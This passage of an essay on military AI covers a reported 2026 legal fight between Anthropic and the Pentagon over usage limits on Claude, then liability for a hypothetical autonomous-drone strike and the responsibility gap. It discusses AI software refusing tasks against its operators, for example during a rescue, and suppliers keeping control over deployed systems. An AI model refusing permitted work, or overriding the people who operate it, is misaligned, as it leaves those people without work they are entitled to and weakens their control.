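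On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

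Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation fell outside the law it was based on, which covers the risk that an "adversary" sabotages or subverts a system. Her injunction doesn't require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic.

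In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case concerned the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState.

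The majority also disagreed with Judge Lin about the government's motive. It concluded that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought this law, too, requires malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

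On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

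Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it can't stop those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Anthropic's usage policy was purely contractual. The company could not enforce it technically, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The appeals court still found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This puts other suppliers in a difficult position, because technical limits are the ones most likely to hold, but on the majority's reading they can also be a reason to exclude the supplier.

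National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. It is uncertain whether that would include the maker of a drone with a locked attack mode. The maker would probably be safer if the purchase contract specified the lock, because the Pentagon would then be getting what it ordered.

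### Who should decide on a lawful use?

The main argument for the government is that it is democratically accountable. Voters can remove it if it misuses force, and legislators and courts can restrain it, but none of them chose a company's founders. The government may also know classified facts that change whether an operation is justified. Thayer (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the operational uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

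People could die because of that uncertainty if software refuses a task during a rescue. A founder who opposed helping an ally could also use the same power to disable the ally's drones. People who admire one company's restraint might be appalled by another's.

On the other hand, a supplier usually knows best how its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals were based on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum take-off weight, and nobody regards that as a veto over air operations. In a free country nobody has to build a weapon, and engineers who expect their software to hit the wrong people have a moral reason not to supply it for that purpose. The law may also lag behind technology, so "all lawful uses" can include uses that nobody has tested.

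An objection based on reliability should come with test results and lapse once the software passes, but one based on values needn't lapse, because no test would settle it. Anthropic objected on reliability and also argued that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so the Pentagon could test only part of its case.

The two sides partly agree. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and Thayer accepts that a company is free to decline. They still disagree about whether a supplier can keep limits on a product the armed forces already depend on, and what a government may do to a company beyond taking its business elsewhere. Clear terms before the purchase would avoid part of the problem, because the armed forces can plan around a limit they know about.

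Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised the same concerns. If so, one company's refusal may change who supplies the software without changing how the Pentagon uses it. Only a public rule would bind all the vendors at once.

### Who answers when the drone hits a minibus?

In the earlier example of the brigade that changed one setting, the enemy jams the link, and the drone destroys a minibus that looks like an armoured carrier from above, killing six people. Nobody meant to hit a minibus, but the strike is unlawful in this example because the brigade could have verified the target and didn't.

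The state's responsibility is the clearest. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. It can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the software chose the target or that a company had approved the drone. But governments make such claims against each other, and victims' families may have no court that will hear them.

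A German case shows that a strike may have few legal consequences even when a person clearly made the decision to order it. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. He relied on an informant and on aerial video in which people were little more than dots. The strike killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because Klein had believed that only insurgents were there. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected relatives' compensation claims, though the government had already made voluntary payments.

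War crimes law depends heavily on what the accused knew and intended. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers people who intentionally direct attacks at civilians, or who launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Unless a provision sets a different standard, the accused must mean to cause a result or know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty. The officer who changed the setting knew only that mistakes were possible, which wouldn't meet that standard.

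The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard, recklessness, for attacks on civilians. A court applying that standard might convict an officer who knew the drone's error rate and knew that the road was busy, but released the drone anyway.

In the earlier example, a search over 25 km² had a 78 per cent chance of at least one false match. Over ten such searches, at least one false match is virtually certain. A commander could therefore know that a campaign will produce mistakes without knowing that any particular attack will be mistaken. Prosecutors usually have to prove what an accused knew about a particular attack, so knowing about the campaign as a whole may have no criminal consequence.

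The doctrine of command responsibility makes a commander liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A drone can't commit a crime, whatever place a theory of "human command" gives it, so the doctrine still leaves a gap in liability. It would apply if a crew had deliberately used the new setting to attack civilians and the brigade commander had ignored the reports.

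The operator bears the least responsibility because no picture arrived. If the link had worked, an operator who mistook the minibus for a carrier after six seconds would have made an honest mistake, which normally rules out intent. An operator who saw children and approved the strike would not have that defence. Armies can also punish negligence or disobedience without proving a war crime, and this is the most likely penalty for the officer who changed the setting without permission.

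### When the company and its staff are liable

The International Criminal Court can try a company's managers and engineers but not the company itself, although some countries can prosecute companies. To convict someone of assisting a war crime, the court must find that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Some other courts have required only that the person knew they were assisting the crime. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas.

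A company that ships drones with a locked confirmation step is in a very different position from van Anraat. Its position would be closer to his if its engineers saw in the flight data that one unit kept hitting minibuses and went on improving that unit's software without saying anything. The company's ethical review may become evidence in such a case, because it records what the company knew.

Writing down as little as possible, as a cautious lawyer might therefore advise reviewers to do, would be bad for civilians and might not protect the company either. Since 1988, American contractors have had a defence against claims over design faults in military equipment. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about but the government didn't. A written warning that the setting removes the operator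 whenever the enemy jams the link would help such a company more than having no record.

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should do more than avoid complicity. They should look for harm they might cause or contribute to, and harm directly linked to their products through a customer. They should then use whatever influence they have to prevent it, try to gain more if they have too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. In armed conflicts they should also respect humanitarian law.

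In the minibus case, a maker that offered "attack if no answer comes" as an ordinary menu option may have contributed to the deaths. A maker whose lock the army broke is linked to the deaths through its product, but did much more to prevent them. Both makers should investigate, and could press the army to restore the confirmation before they send it the next update.

The principles are not legally binding, but they are useful in practice because they separate a company's responsibility from the state's. A manufacturer that sells drones to any customer for whom it can get an export licence complies with export law, but under the principles it must still ask what the customer will do with the drones.

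### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Sparrow argued that we can't fairly blame the programmers if they warned of the risks, or the commander if the weapon's choices were unpredictable, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. He concluded that it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can fairly take the blame for a death.

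Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander accepts the risk by releasing the weapon, as a gunner does when firing a shell that may land short. This argument holds if the commander knew roughly how often the drone errs and over what kind of ground, but not if the commander relied on a brochure's accuracy figure or didn't know that an update had changed the drone's behaviour. Blycha and colleagues make a similar point about civil law, where the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the exact way it came about need not be. Anyone could have predicted that a drone looking for vehicles would eventually hit a civilian one, even though nobody could have predicted that it would hit this minibus.

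Another reply is that the gap isn't new, as Kunduz suggests. Dozens of people died, a known officer gave the order, and no court convicted him. Autonomy makes the problem worse, because a prosecutor could ask Klein what he had believed about the tankers, but nobody believed anything about the minibus. Still, much of the gap exists because war crimes law requires strong proof of intent, which protects soldiers who make honest mistakes with any weapon.

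The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which families could claim compensation from states for serious violations even when nobody had criminal intent. An army that had to pay for each unlawful strike would have a reason to check its drones' settings. Few states are likely to accept this liability voluntarily, and compensation isn't the same as blame, but it would be more than most families get now.

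Better records would close part of the gap. According to Blycha and colleagues, existing technical protocols can show that an AI agent was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each system to an identified person or organisation and having software check the legal limits at the time of each act. A drone without a communications link couldn't consult such a register, so it would have to carry the limits on board, along with the name of the officer who last changed them. That name wouldn't establish the officer's guilt, but it would give investigators a starting point.

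Armies could make it an offence to release a drone outside the conditions that its weapons review approved. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the officer knew the conditions and ignored them, not that anyone meant to kill civilians. The officer could face trial even if the drone missed.

### What a company review can add to public rules

A company review is most useful for the demands that depend on the weapon's design. The Red Cross wants users to be able to predict a weapon's effects, and the maker can measure false matches over snow, forest and farmland before anyone buys the drone. It can test thousands of link failures in simulation, including ones an army wouldn't think to try. It can also find out whether operators notice an ambulance at the edge of the screen, and change the screen if they don't. A maker that has collected this information saves governments time in their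 own legal reviews and removes an excuse for skipping them.

A company can't provide responsible command. Its employees don't know what a particular attack is meant to achieve, so they can't weigh that aim against the danger to people nearby, and they have no authority over the officer who can. The company also can't carry out the weapons review, which remains the state's duty.

A company can recommend limits on area, time and targets, such as a maximum search area of four square kilometres per drone near a busy road, and can even make them the factory settings. But these limits bind an officer who is losing drones to jamming only when the defence ministry writes them into the weapon's approval and the unit's orders, and is prepared to punish whoever changes them.
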